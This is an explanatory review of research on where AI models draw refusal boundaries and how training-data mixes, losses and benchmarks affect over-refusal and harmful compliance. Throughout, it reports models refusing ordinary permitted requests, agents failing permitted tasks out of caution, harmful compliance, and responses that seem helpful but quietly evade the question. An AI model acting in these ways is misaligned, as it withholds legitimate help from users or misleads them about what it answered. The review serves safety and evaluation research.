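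Refusal training often produces more unsafe responses than training on partial answers, as OpenAI's controlled comparison found for dual-use prompts. Safe completions don't eliminate the problem, however. In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the most useful safe responses to dual-use requests. When it did give an unsafe one and was shown the request again, it often correctly identified that the request called for a limited answer. It had identified the risk but hadn't kept to the limit while writing. More examples of where to draw the refusal boundary won't correct that. The training data needs pairs of responses to the same request, one that stops at the right level of detail and one that goes too far.

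Refusal is still the best choice where even a small leak could be catastrophic, as with help making a pathogen more dangerous.

The opposite worry is that a partial answer can amount to a refusal. Kim and Kim found responses that sounded helpful but avoided the question, such as one that began a football tip by explaining that an AI can't kick a ball. For the model trained on reasons alone, a lenient judge counted 75% of the responses to OKTest as answers, while human reviewers counted 58%. Users may not notice that such a response is incomplete, and may act on safety advice that leaves something out.

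The best remedy is to say in the response what it leaves out. GPT-5's reply about the pyrotechnic charge did this in its first sentence. Kim and Kim's results suggest putting the statement later and tailoring it to the request, although nobody has tested that on dual-use questions. A good training response to the closed-room question might start with the fumes and the need to get out, then end by saying that it leaves out amounts because they would help someone make the gas on purpose.

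## Setting the mix of training examples

A developer can label every request correctly, write good responses and still train a model that refuses too much, because the refusals outweigh the rest of the data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe this happening to a small Portuguese-language model. They expanded the harmful requests in its training data from 50 to 465 but left the ordinary examples at 200. The model then refused every harmful test request and half of the harmless ones. With 1,700 ordinary examples, it refused 24% of the harmless requests. That fell to 12% when they also added helpful answers to sensitive requests, such as how to help a friend in crisis.

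*DataRx* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in three larger open models. A bigger share of safety data generally made them safer but also more likely to over-refuse. The amount needed varied between datasets. A few examples from the Aegis dataset were enough, and adding more sometimes made the models less safe again.

The right number of borderline examples depends on the rest of the training data and on which error the developer wants to correct. The most detailed evidence comes from López-Ávila and colleagues' study of political manipulation.

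### Refusing part of a topic

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model that refuses to help with political manipulation but still answers questions about politics. They point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant could run on the same model but need different boundaries within that topic. Existing safety classifiers can't make such distinctions. For example, Llama Guard 3's election category covers only false information about how elections work.

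In one of their boundary pairs, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in implementing a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Newspaper columnists often make such arguments, so refusing makes sense only for a product that has to stay neutral. T(x) might be 1 here for the public-sector assistant and 0 for a general chatbot. The researchers accept that the choice is about values and say that such policies should be transparent. A developer with several products can share most of its safety data between them but has to label requests like this one separately for each.

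The training method leaves the original model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter, so each product could have its own adapter. However, López-Ávila and colleagues tested only one boundary.

To create the harmful requests, they divided politics into subtopics, divided those into specific points, and generated requests about each point in the voices of 38 personas, from moderates to radicals. The training runs combined different parts of the data in the table.

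| Part of the mix | Examples | Response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests | 32,405 to 40,401 | Qwen3-8B's refusal | Cross-entropy |
| Harmful halves of boundary pairs | 36,883 | Qwen3-8B's refusal | Cross-entropy |
| Harmless halves of boundary pairs | About 5,000 | Qwen3-8B's answer | Divergence penalty |
| General harmless requests | About 5,000 | Another model's answer or Qwen3-8B's | Divergence penalty |
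| Surface-dangerous requests | 11,955 | Qwen3-8B's answer | Divergence penalty |

#### Different losses for harmful and harmless requests

Cross-entropy is the usual fine-tuning loss, which makes the given refusal more probable. For harmless requests, training instead penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. At each token of the response, the penalty is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σᵥ π₀(v) log(π₀(v)/π(v))

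where π₀ is the frozen original model, π is the model in training, and v runs over the possible next tokens. The push on the score of token v is π₀(v) − π(v). When training starts, the two models are identical and the harmless examples have no effect. Suppose the original model would begin its answer to a question about an election with "Sorry" 2% of the time, and learning to refuse manipulation has raised this to 40%. The penalty then pushes the score of "Sorry" down with a strength of 0.38, and it stops pushing once the probability is back at 2%. The harmless examples that matter most are therefore those to which refusals have spread, and many of these lie near the boundary.

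The penalty can only restore the original model's behavior. That works for Qwen3-8B, which refused just 2% of XSTest prompts before this training. It would not help a model that already refuses too much, such as the Llama 2 chat models. A developer would have to train such a model on helpful answers with cross-entropy, as Chen and colleagues did.

The choice of response still matters under this penalty because training compares the two models on that response's text. If another model wrote the text, the comparison may cover wording that Qwen3-8B would rarely produce. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to the general requests with Qwen3-8B's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. They also checked that the new answers were not refusals, so the source of the text may not explain the whole improvement.

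Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, the method on which the political study builds, give a mathematical reason to use a model's own responses. Suppose a safety filter accepts a share α of the responses that the original model p would give to a request. Let p⁺ be the original model's responses with the rejected ones removed. Then any distribution r over accepted responses satisfies

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

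The last term is zero only when r equals p⁺, so keeping the model's own accepted responses gives the smallest possible change. If the filter accepts 98% of the answers to a harmless request, that change is 0.02. If the model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time and the filter accepts only those refusals, the change is 3.0, and collecting enough refusals takes many attempts. Lee and colleagues therefore tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, then leave this instruction out of the training example. The instruction can change which refusals the model writes, so the result is no longer exactly the smallest change.

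On Qwen3-1.7B, their method left over-refusal on XSTest at 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after training on short, templated refusals. It also produced fewer harmful responses on HarmBench (29% compared with 39%). The low over-refusal is consistent with Kim and Kim's finding that training on stock phrases makes models worse.

### What each part of the mix corrects

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too often. After four passes through the data in the strongest setting, Qwen3-8B refused 85% of requests for political manipulation, up from 9%. As noted earlier, its refusals on XSTest also rose from 2% to 74%, while its unsafe responses on three broader tests almost disappeared. The training covered only politics, so the model probably became more likely to refuse anything that sounded suspicious.

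Adding the harmless halves of boundary pairs to the training data prevented many of the wrong refusals of borderline requests. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this on 1,539 new pairs from an earlier version of their request generator. When they trained a model on 4,986 harmless halves and 32,405 harmful requests, refusals of the harmless test requests fell from 33% to 4%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer requests and wrongly answered 64 more.

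The next table, which shows Qwen3-8B after 12 passes, suggests that the improvement did not come from adding just any harmless data. The first three columns of figures show the share of requests refused, and the last shows the rate of unsafe responses on the broader tests, which was 26% before training.

| Added to the refusals | Harmful halves | Harmless halves | XSTest | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
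| Nothing | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| General requests, another model's answers | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| General requests, Qwen3-8B's answers | 89.8% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| General requests, another model's answers, plus harmless halves | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Training on 5,000 general requests removed most of the over-refusal on XSTest, but the model still refused 53% of the harmless political requests near the boundary. Adding 5,000 harmless requests from boundary pairs reduced that to 4.6% without changing the XSTest result. Boundary pairs seem to reduce over-refusal on the topics they cover and have little effect elsewhere, so a developer needs pairs for each topic where over-refusal is a problem.

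Most of the gain in broader safety disappeared once the mix included general harmless requests. A developer who wants broad safety should train on a broad range of harmful requests. López-Ávila and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues did this with the same model. The resulting model averaged 5.6% unsafe responses across the three tests, with only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest.

Training on surface-dangerous requests, such as a question about morphine in a chemistry course, sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Its effect on safety is less clear. According to the paper's text, unsafe responses also fell, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible because training on refusals alone had already left almost no unsafe responses.

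The main result on boundary pairs held up in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Adding the harmless halves reduced its refusals of harmless test requests from 82% to 29%, and its refusals of harmful ones fell from 85% to 81%. The model still refused many harmless requests, so a mix that works for one model may not be enough for another. Repeating three of the Qwen3-8B mixes with a second random seed changed the refusal rate by at most 6.5 percentage points on harmless halves and 8 on XSTest. The effect of the pairs is far larger than this variation, but some other differences between mixes are not.

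All the evidence concerns political persuasion, and most of it comes from one model. Some comparisons are imperfectly matched. For instance, the rows of the last table use three different versions of the harmful data. The test requests also came from a language model, and at least one is about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened.

### Requests that drop out of the data

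A method that trains a model on its own refusals can only use requests that the model refuses. López-Ávila and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful request and used a classifier, WildGuard, to check whether it had. With one attempt per request, 8,009 of about 40,000 requests (19.88%) produced no accepted refusal. An ordinary pipeline would silently discard these and train on the rest. This is a serious flaw because the requests a model answers even when told to refuse may be among the hardest for it to learn to refuse.

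The researchers tried several repairs. One attaches a general-purpose refusal from elsewhere in the data to each failed request. Another retries with progressively stronger instructions, which left only 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal. A third retries first, then attaches general-purpose refusals to the requests that still lack one.

Borrowing takes little computation, but the refusal has no connection to the request, and Kim and Kim's results suggest that this encourages over-refusal. There was a hint of this effect when the mix used another model's answers to the general requests. Over-refusal on XSTest was then 25.2% with borrowed refusals and 15.2% without any repair. With Qwen3-8B's own answers to those requests, the rates were about the same (4.4% and 5.2%). López-Ávila and colleagues don't rank the repairs or show that recovering the lost requests produces a better model. Retrying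 still seems the better default, since it only takes more computation and produces refusals written for the request.

The same gap can occur on the harmless side, where it is easier to overlook. The filter for surface-dangerous requests discarded any that Qwen3-8B refused, although these refusals are the mistakes the data should correct. It removed only 63 requests here because the model rarely over-refuses. With a more cautious model, it could remove most of the useful examples. A developer should count the discarded requests on each side, check which topics they come from, and have a person or another model write the missing responses.

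### Balancing difficult harmful requests

López-Ávila and colleagues needed only one harmless example for every six or seven harmful requests, but that ratio doesn't transfer to other settings. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used equal numbers of harmless and harmful examples in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, and even that was not enough.

The researchers worked with harmful requests disguised as role play or hypothetical scenarios. They sampled 64 responses to each request from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a vote of three classifiers to label each response harmful or safe. They kept the 2,388 requests that produced both kinds of response. These requests are borderline for the model, though any person would refuse them. The researchers then trained the model on half of them, paired with its own safe responses, both with and without an equal number of harmless requests in the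 same style.

| Training data | Disguised harmful: complied | Disguised harmless: refused | Ordinary harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half, plus harmless requests | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, plus harmless requests | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The harmless requests undid more than half of the damage and reduced safety only slightly, but over-refusal remained at more than twice its original level. They may have achieved less than the political pairs partly because Gupta and colleagues trained on helpful answers with a cross-entropy loss, which doesn't keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Another possible reason is that the harmless requests matched the harmful ones only in style, whereas each political pair shared a specific subject.

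Choosing the hardest harmful requests rather than a random half lowered compliance with harmful requests by 2.8 points, but it raised refusals of disguised harmless requests by 19 points. Difficult harmful examples move the refusal boundary further than ordinary ones, but the experiment doesn't show that they improve it. A developer who adds them should expect to need more harmless look-alikes as well.

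### Setting a limit for each example

With a fixed mix, every example of the same kind has the same weight in the loss. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead set a limit for each example and let training find the weights. The model has to stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions, subject to

- π(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every harmful request x
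- π(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every harmless request x

where ε_U and ε_H are thresholds that the developer chooses. Each example has a weight that grows while the model breaks its limit and shrinks towards zero once the model meets it comfortably. The weight therefore collects on the examples that are hardest to satisfy, much as only the nearest examples determine the maximum-margin line.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the worst 5% of violations averaged 0.09, compared with 0.31 when the limit applied only to the average. The model refused all the held-out harmful requests, and its win rate for helpfulness fell by 5%. Other methods that reached the same refusal rate lowered it by 9%. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the method works on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

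The method also has a weakness near the boundary, because a mislabelled request has a limit too, and meeting that limit will distort the model's behaviour. Hounie and colleagues reduce the damage by allowing individual limits to be relaxed, with a penalty for doing so. The weights could also help to find mislabelled requests, since an example whose weight is still high at the end of training may conflict with others around it and is worth rechecking.

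### Separating look-alikes before safety training

Lu and colleagues changed the order of training instead of the mix of examples. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds the short stage described earlier, which teaches the model to distinguish requests that only look dangerous from harmful ones before it learns to refuse anything.

The theory concerns how training on one request x changes the model's output for another request x′. Let z(x) be the scores the model gives to possible first tokens of its response, which largely determine whether it refuses. After one small training step, the change in the log-probabilities for x′ is approximately

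−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y), with K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

Here η is the step size, G is the error signal from training on x with response y, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. K measures how strongly the two requests are coupled. As described earlier, this coupling stayed strong between harmful requests and look-alikes throughout ordinary safety training, so more of that training would not have separated them.

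Reducing K directly would take too much computation. DCR works instead on h(x), the model's internal representation of a request at a middle layer, while the later layers stay frozen. Lu and colleagues justify this with a proposition that in this case gives

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + Δ

where c is a constant, Q is a matrix that weights the features, and Δ is a small remainder. If this were right, making two representations less similar would force K down. But the inequality can't hold in general. If the two representations point in opposite directions, the right side is negative when Δ is small enough, and the size of K can't be. The proof goes wrong near the end, where it replaces an upper bound with a smaller quantity. The proposition is better read as a plausible guess, which measurements support. After the DCR stage, K between harmful requests and look-alikes was substantially lower,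 while other pairs changed only slightly.

The loss in this stage compares pairs of requests by the cosine similarity s of their representations. A harmful request and a look-alike push each other apart with a weight of

max(0, s − 0.25)

A pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.55, a pair at 0.3 has a weight of 0.05, and a pair below 0.25 has no effect. The stage therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model confuses most. It also pulls requests of the same kind together. The stage took less than a minute of GPU time.

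The gains described earlier for Llama-3-8B also appeared in the other two models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench-Hard instead of 34%, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests barely changed, from 95% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from answering 72% to 83%, and its share of safe responses rose from 72% to 81%. (The paper's additional tests give 93%, not 83%, for what seems to be the same model, so the exact gain is uncertain.) The ratio of harmful requests to look-alikes made some difference. On PHTest, another set of look-alikes, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 80% at one to one, 86% at two to one and 82% at five to one.

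DCR lowers answer quality. An AI judge preferred the two larger models' answers to those of models without the extra stage only 46% of the time. A rival method that edits the model's internal activations lowered quality more. On Qwen2.5-7B, it answered just as many OR-Bench-Hard prompts, but the judge preferred its answers only 36% of the time.

DCR is worth trying when adding look-alikes to the training data achieves little, as it did for two of Lu and colleagues' models. It needs requests that clearly belong to one group or the other. The developer should leave out a disputed request, such as the closed-room question, until its label is settled, because a wrong label would push it and similar requests towards the wrong group.

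### Choosing a mix step by step

The developer should start with a base mix of clear refusals and ordinary examples, and vary their proportions first. Menezes and colleagues did this in six runs, raising the share of ordinary examples from 10% to 60% and keeping everything else fixed. Over-refusal fell from 32% at a 10% share to 6% at 50%, then rose to 12% at 60%. They recommend a 40% share, based on a score that treats refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones as equally bad. The procedure is sound, but they tested each mix on only 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests, and the rise from 6% to 12% was a difference of two requests. These tests are too small to justify using the 40% figure elsewhere.

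The developer then adds the boundary pairs, roughly doubling their number at each step and leaving the rest of the data unchanged. One additional run should replace the pairs with the same number of ordinary harmless examples, to show whether the pairs themselves caused any improvement. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each pass through the data, because López-Ávila and colleagues found that longer training can reduce over-refusal while making the model less safe.

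Both error rates should be measured on responses the model writes. In one of Menezes and colleagues' earlier attempts at preference training, the model learned to rank nearly all its training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

Plotting the two errors against each other eliminates any checkpoint that is worse than another on both. To choose among the rest, the developer needs a cost for each error, preferably decided before anyone sees the results. Let H again be the cost of a wrong answer and O the cost of a wrong refusal. If a share q of the requests near the boundary should be refused, the expected cost per request is

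q × H × (harmful compliance) + (1 − q) × O × (over-refusal)

Suppose a developer is adding pairs about household products, q is 20%, and O is 1. The error rates in this table are invented, though the first and last rows resemble the political results. The last two columns give the cost per 1,000 requests.

| Pairs added | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Cost if H = 10 | Cost if H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
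| 0 | 33% | 8.0% | 424 | 1,864 |
| 500 | 18% | 8.5% | 314 | 1,844 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 270 | 1,980 |
| 2,000 | 6% | 11.0% | 268 | 2,248 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 12.5% | 282 | 2,532 |

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the mixes with 1,000 and 2,000 pairs have the best weighted error scores. The difference of 2 between them is meaningless because, with 1,500 test requests on each side, a harmful compliance rate near 10% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which alone changes the score by 30. The developer could reasonably choose 1,000 pairs, which is less work and leaves harmful compliance lower. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad, 500 pairs is nominally best, but almost all the remaining weighted error comes from harmful answers. More harmless examples can't fix that, so the developer should try better refusal data or a separate classifier.

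The share of requests near the boundary that are harmful, q, matters as much as H and O. In the political study, adding the harmless halves was worthwhile if H/O was below about 6.9 × (1 − q)/q. This threshold is 6.9 if half of those requests are harmful, as in the test set, but 62 if only a tenth are. A developer should therefore estimate q from real traffic for each product. If the developers of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant agree on the labels, they could then use the same training runs but choose different checkpoints.

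## Measuring both sides of the boundary

To choose between training mixes, a developer needs both error rates, because either one alone can be misleading. Weidener and colleagues found nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts. The same nine refused from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6) of harmless biology prompts. Models can also score alike on harmless requests but differ on harmful ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, collected scores from HELM Safety, a set of safety tests run by Stanford. GPT-5 and Grok-4 both scored 0.97 on XSTest, but on HarmBench's harmful requests GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 only 0.40.

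Weidener and colleagues combine the two rates in a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that refuses everything or nothing. It is at least 0.92 for Grok 4.20 and at most 0.09 for Kimi K2.6. J gives both errors the same weight, so expected loss is a better measure for a developer who has already decided how bad each error is.

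### What each test can detect

XSTest checks whether alarming words alone trigger a refusal. It has 250 harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated, so it now does little to separate the best models. A sharp drop in a model's XSTest score is still a useful warning that training has made the model react to words such as "kill".

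OR-Bench is far larger, with about 80,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and a separate set of toxic ones. Most of the harmless requests are fairly easy. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 10% of them, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it refused 74% of the OR-Bench-Hard subset. Scoring methods also differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a small version, with 150 prompts of each kind, that is scored by a program that looks for refusal phrases. Interpreting an OR-Bench score therefore requires knowing which subset and scoring method were used.

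Neither test applies the developer's own policy. For that, the developer needs boundary pairs kept out of training. It should hold out whole subtopics, because a generator that wrote the training pairs will probably write near-copies for the test. A pair should count as correct only if the model answers one half and refuses the other. A model that refuses everything then scores 0, while ordinary accuracy would give it 50%. By this count, adding harmless halves to the political training data raised López-Ávila and colleagues' model from between 59% and 67% of pairs to between 84% and 88%. (These are ranges because the published rates treat the two halves separately.)

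Used together, XSTest and the pairs give a rough idea of where the boundary went.

| XSTest, harmless requests | Harmless halves of pairs | Harmful halves of pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | The boundary moved as intended |
| Answers | Refuses | Refuses | The model refuses the whole topic |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The model has become cautious in general |
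| Answers | Answers | Answers | The refusals had little effect |

Requests like the closed-room question don't belong in these scores until someone has decided how to label them. The developer can still record how often the model refuses them, without counting those refusals as errors, and compare that rate with the rule once one exists.

### An audit of both errors

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* covers 21 open models, four English-language test sets and more than 7 million responses. AI judges labeled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table gives some of the results on OR-Bench.

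| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all the models, the two errors had almost no correlation (−0.032). With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, so a moderate one remains possible. The result also doesn't show that a developer can make one model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Models differ in how well they tell the two apart, and those differences can hide the trade-off within each model.

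Averages also hide differences between topics. On ToxiGen, a test about hostility towards social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. Airavata's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 4.2% overall and 9.0% for prompts about mental disability. A developer should calculate both error rates separately for each group and topic that the policy covers.

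The audit's XSTest figures need correcting before anyone reuses them. Every over-refusal rate corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 450, the size of the full test, but only 250 of those requests are harmless. The audit therefore seems to have divided by 450 instead of 250. If so, the true rates are 1.8 times as high. Llama-2-7B's would be 17.6% instead of 9.8%, much closer to the 20% that Chen and colleagues measured.

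### Why judges disagree about harm

The audit used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Their over-refusal rates for the models had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two over-refusal rates were 8.6% and 8.7%, while the harmful-compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%. Their judgments differed mostly on responses that helped indirectly, included a partial disclaimer or opened with a safety warning, as many responses near the boundary do.

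A very small difference in strictness can produce a tenfold gap between the harmful-response rates that two judges report, partly because harmful responses are rare. Suppose a model gives one 0.1% of the time, and a judge catches them all but also flags 1% of the acceptable responses. The judge will report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The same 1% error would raise an over-refusal rate of 8.6% only to 9.5%.

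One of the researchers reviewed 50 disagreements between the judges to find out which was better. The paper reports that this person agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and with the Qwen judge in 41. The two counts cannot both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases, because the reviewer could agree with only one judge each time, so the check is no reason to prefer either judge.

A developer can instead have people label a random sample of responses, including ones the judge considered safe, and correct the reported rate:

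true rate = (reported rate − f)/(t − f)

Here t is the share of harmful responses the judge catches, and f is the share of acceptable ones it wrongly flags. In the example above, t is 100% and f is 1%, which gives an estimate of 0.1%. If f in the sample had been 0.9%, the estimate would have been 0.2%, twice as high. At such low rates, it is better for people to read every response the judge flags (about 110 out of 10,000 here), though the sample is still needed to estimate how many harmful responses the judge misses.

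### Responses that fall in the middle

Many safety tests give 1 point for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five well-known tests on 26 small models with at most 4 billion parameters. Judges scored more than 700,000 of the responses, and ambiguous verdicts dominated. Some of these responses were gibberish or unrelated to the request, so a model too weak to follow a harmful instruction got half marks for safety.

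The average score is the share of safe responses plus half the share of ambiguous ones. Two hypothetical models show how much the score depends on the value assigned to an ambiguous response.

| Model | Safe | Ambiguous | Harmful | Score if ambiguous = 0.5 | Score if ambiguous = 1 | Score if ambiguous = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 55 | 90 | 20 |
| B | 55% | 10% | 35% | 60 | 65 | 55 |

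Model B is slightly ahead under the usual scoring, far behind if ambiguous responses count as safe, and far ahead if they count as failures. Shaik and colleagues found that reasonable scoring choices like these also significantly changed the rankings of real models. Rankings were steadier on a test of 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts, where there was less for a weak model to misunderstand.

Large models rarely write gibberish, so the problem is probably smaller for them, but safe completions could bring it back. On HarmBench, the middle score is for responses that neither comply nor explicitly refuse, such as safety advice given in reply to a harmful request. If a developer replaces flat refusals with such responses, the model's safety score could fall even if no response became more harmful. It is safer to publish the share of responses at each of the three scores and to judge those with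 the middle score against the policy.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

*Toward a safer future*, published by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduced a Safety Index that covers both errors. The index combines four public tests, including a version of OR-Bench, with the firm's own test of common techniques for getting around refusals. It is a weighted mean that counts refusing harmful requests more heavily than answering harmless ones.

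Such a mean can give very different models the same score. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, and so would one that refused 88% and answered 82%. The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles disputed requests.

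Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services and ran open models locally, without safety classifiers. Leaving out the classifiers is realistic for open models, because someone who downloads one can do the same. But a proprietary model's score reflects both its training and the provider's system around it, so the launch article separates refusals by the model from blocks by that system.

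Claude Fable 5 shows why tests should separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. After its launch in June 2026, users complained about blocked requests, as Anthropic had expected. The classifiers covered biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs. When one triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system notified the user. A test that looks for refusal phrases would miss the block and attribute Opus's answer to Fable. A test that counts every block as a refusal would make Fable's training look overcautious, and a developer might then add harmless examples to safety data that didn't need them.

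The best way to isolate the classifiers is to send the same requests to the same model with and without them. Claude Mythos 5 made this partly possible because it is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, but few people had access to it. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous test from June, used harmless academic questions with Opus 4.8 as the control. This comparison is weaker because the two models could also differ in what they refuse. According to the paper, Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the results apply only to the time of the test.

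Block rates also depend on what the provider counts. Anthropic's figure for Fable was less than 5% of sessions, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier classifier system refused 0.38% of production traffic. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.38% chance of being blocked, about 5% of sessions with 13 exchanges would contain at least one block. An average over all users also doesn't show which users are blocked most. If 2% of sessions were about biology and the classifier blocked all of them and nothing else, the overall rate would be 2%, but the model would be useless to biologists.

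After the August update narrowed the biology classifier, Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but it now sent them to Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 has its own safeguards and passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does. Because classifiers and fallback models change, anyone who reports a refusal rate for such a system should give the date of the test.

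When classifiers run in two stages, measurements should count only the final decision. Anthropic has described a design in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and a more accurate one rechecks those the first flags. If the first flagged 5% of exchanges and the second confirmed one in 25 of them, the system would block only 0.2% of all exchanges.

Developers can also look for both errors in live traffic. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* how Claude notes after each response whether the request was potentially harmful and whether it refused. They use the notes to detect misuse, but counting the harmless requests Claude refused and the harmful ones it answered would give a rough estimate of each error. However, a model that refuses a harmless request after misreading it will probably record the request as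 harmful, so the count would miss those refusals.

Counting the conversations flagged by the notes would also greatly exaggerate the amount of harm. On Fable 5, the notes flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 10 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, the method would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. The flags are still good enough for deciding which conversations people should review.

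### Other languages

A boundary that is well placed in English can be misplaced in another language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three older open models in 23 languages, grouped by how much web text is available in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the best-supported group, which includes English and Chinese. The rate fell to 78.9% in a middle group that includes Thai and Hindi, and to 43.9% in a group that includes Swahili and Khmer. In this last group the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so a developer who checked only for over-refusal would have missed the problem. As noted earlier, Llama 2 also answered MORBench's harmless requests much more often in French and Japanese than in English.

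The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found the direction inside each model that separates the two in well-supported languages, and it usually separated them well in other languages too. But harmful requests in the least-supported languages scored lower along it. On the severity scale used earlier, a request that scores 7 in English might score 4.5 in Yoruba while the line stays at 5.

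Correcting the fault therefore takes fairly little labelled data. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language often improved a classifier that used the model's internal scores. With 32 of each, the researchers used such a classifier to steer the models' responses. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the least-supported languages grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

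### Agents that use tools

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may learn only partway through a task that an action is not allowed. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the tasks in *AGENTBOUNDARY* in groups of four. The tasks in each group share the same tools and workflow but differ in how risky they look and whether they are permitted. The examples in this table are illustrations.

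| Looks | Permitted? | Example | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Yes | Send this month's sales totals to the finance team | Complete it |
| Risky | Yes | Send customers' passport numbers to the fraud team, which has written approval | Complete it |
| Routine | No | Send the usual customer file to a new address, which turns out to be outside the company | Stop |
| Risky | No | Steal customers' passport numbers | Refuse |

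In the third task only the address has changed, and the agent has to look it up to discover the problem. A test of the instruction alone would miss this, so Yang and colleagues had judges examine every tool call and the state of the system afterwards. The next table gives results for the two difficult kinds of task, with 1,000 of each.

| Model | Risky-looking, permitted: completed | Routine-looking, forbidden: handled safely |
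|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two versions of Qwen suggest that models fail permitted tasks mainly because of caution rather than lack of skill. The uncensored version completed 90% of these tasks, so most of them seem to be within the ordinary version's ability. Safety alone doesn't explain a low completion rate, since Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many tasks. The exact rates are less certain. Human and automatic helpfulness scores were within one point of each other 91% of the time, but on a scale of 0 to 3 with a pass mark of 2, one point can decide the result.

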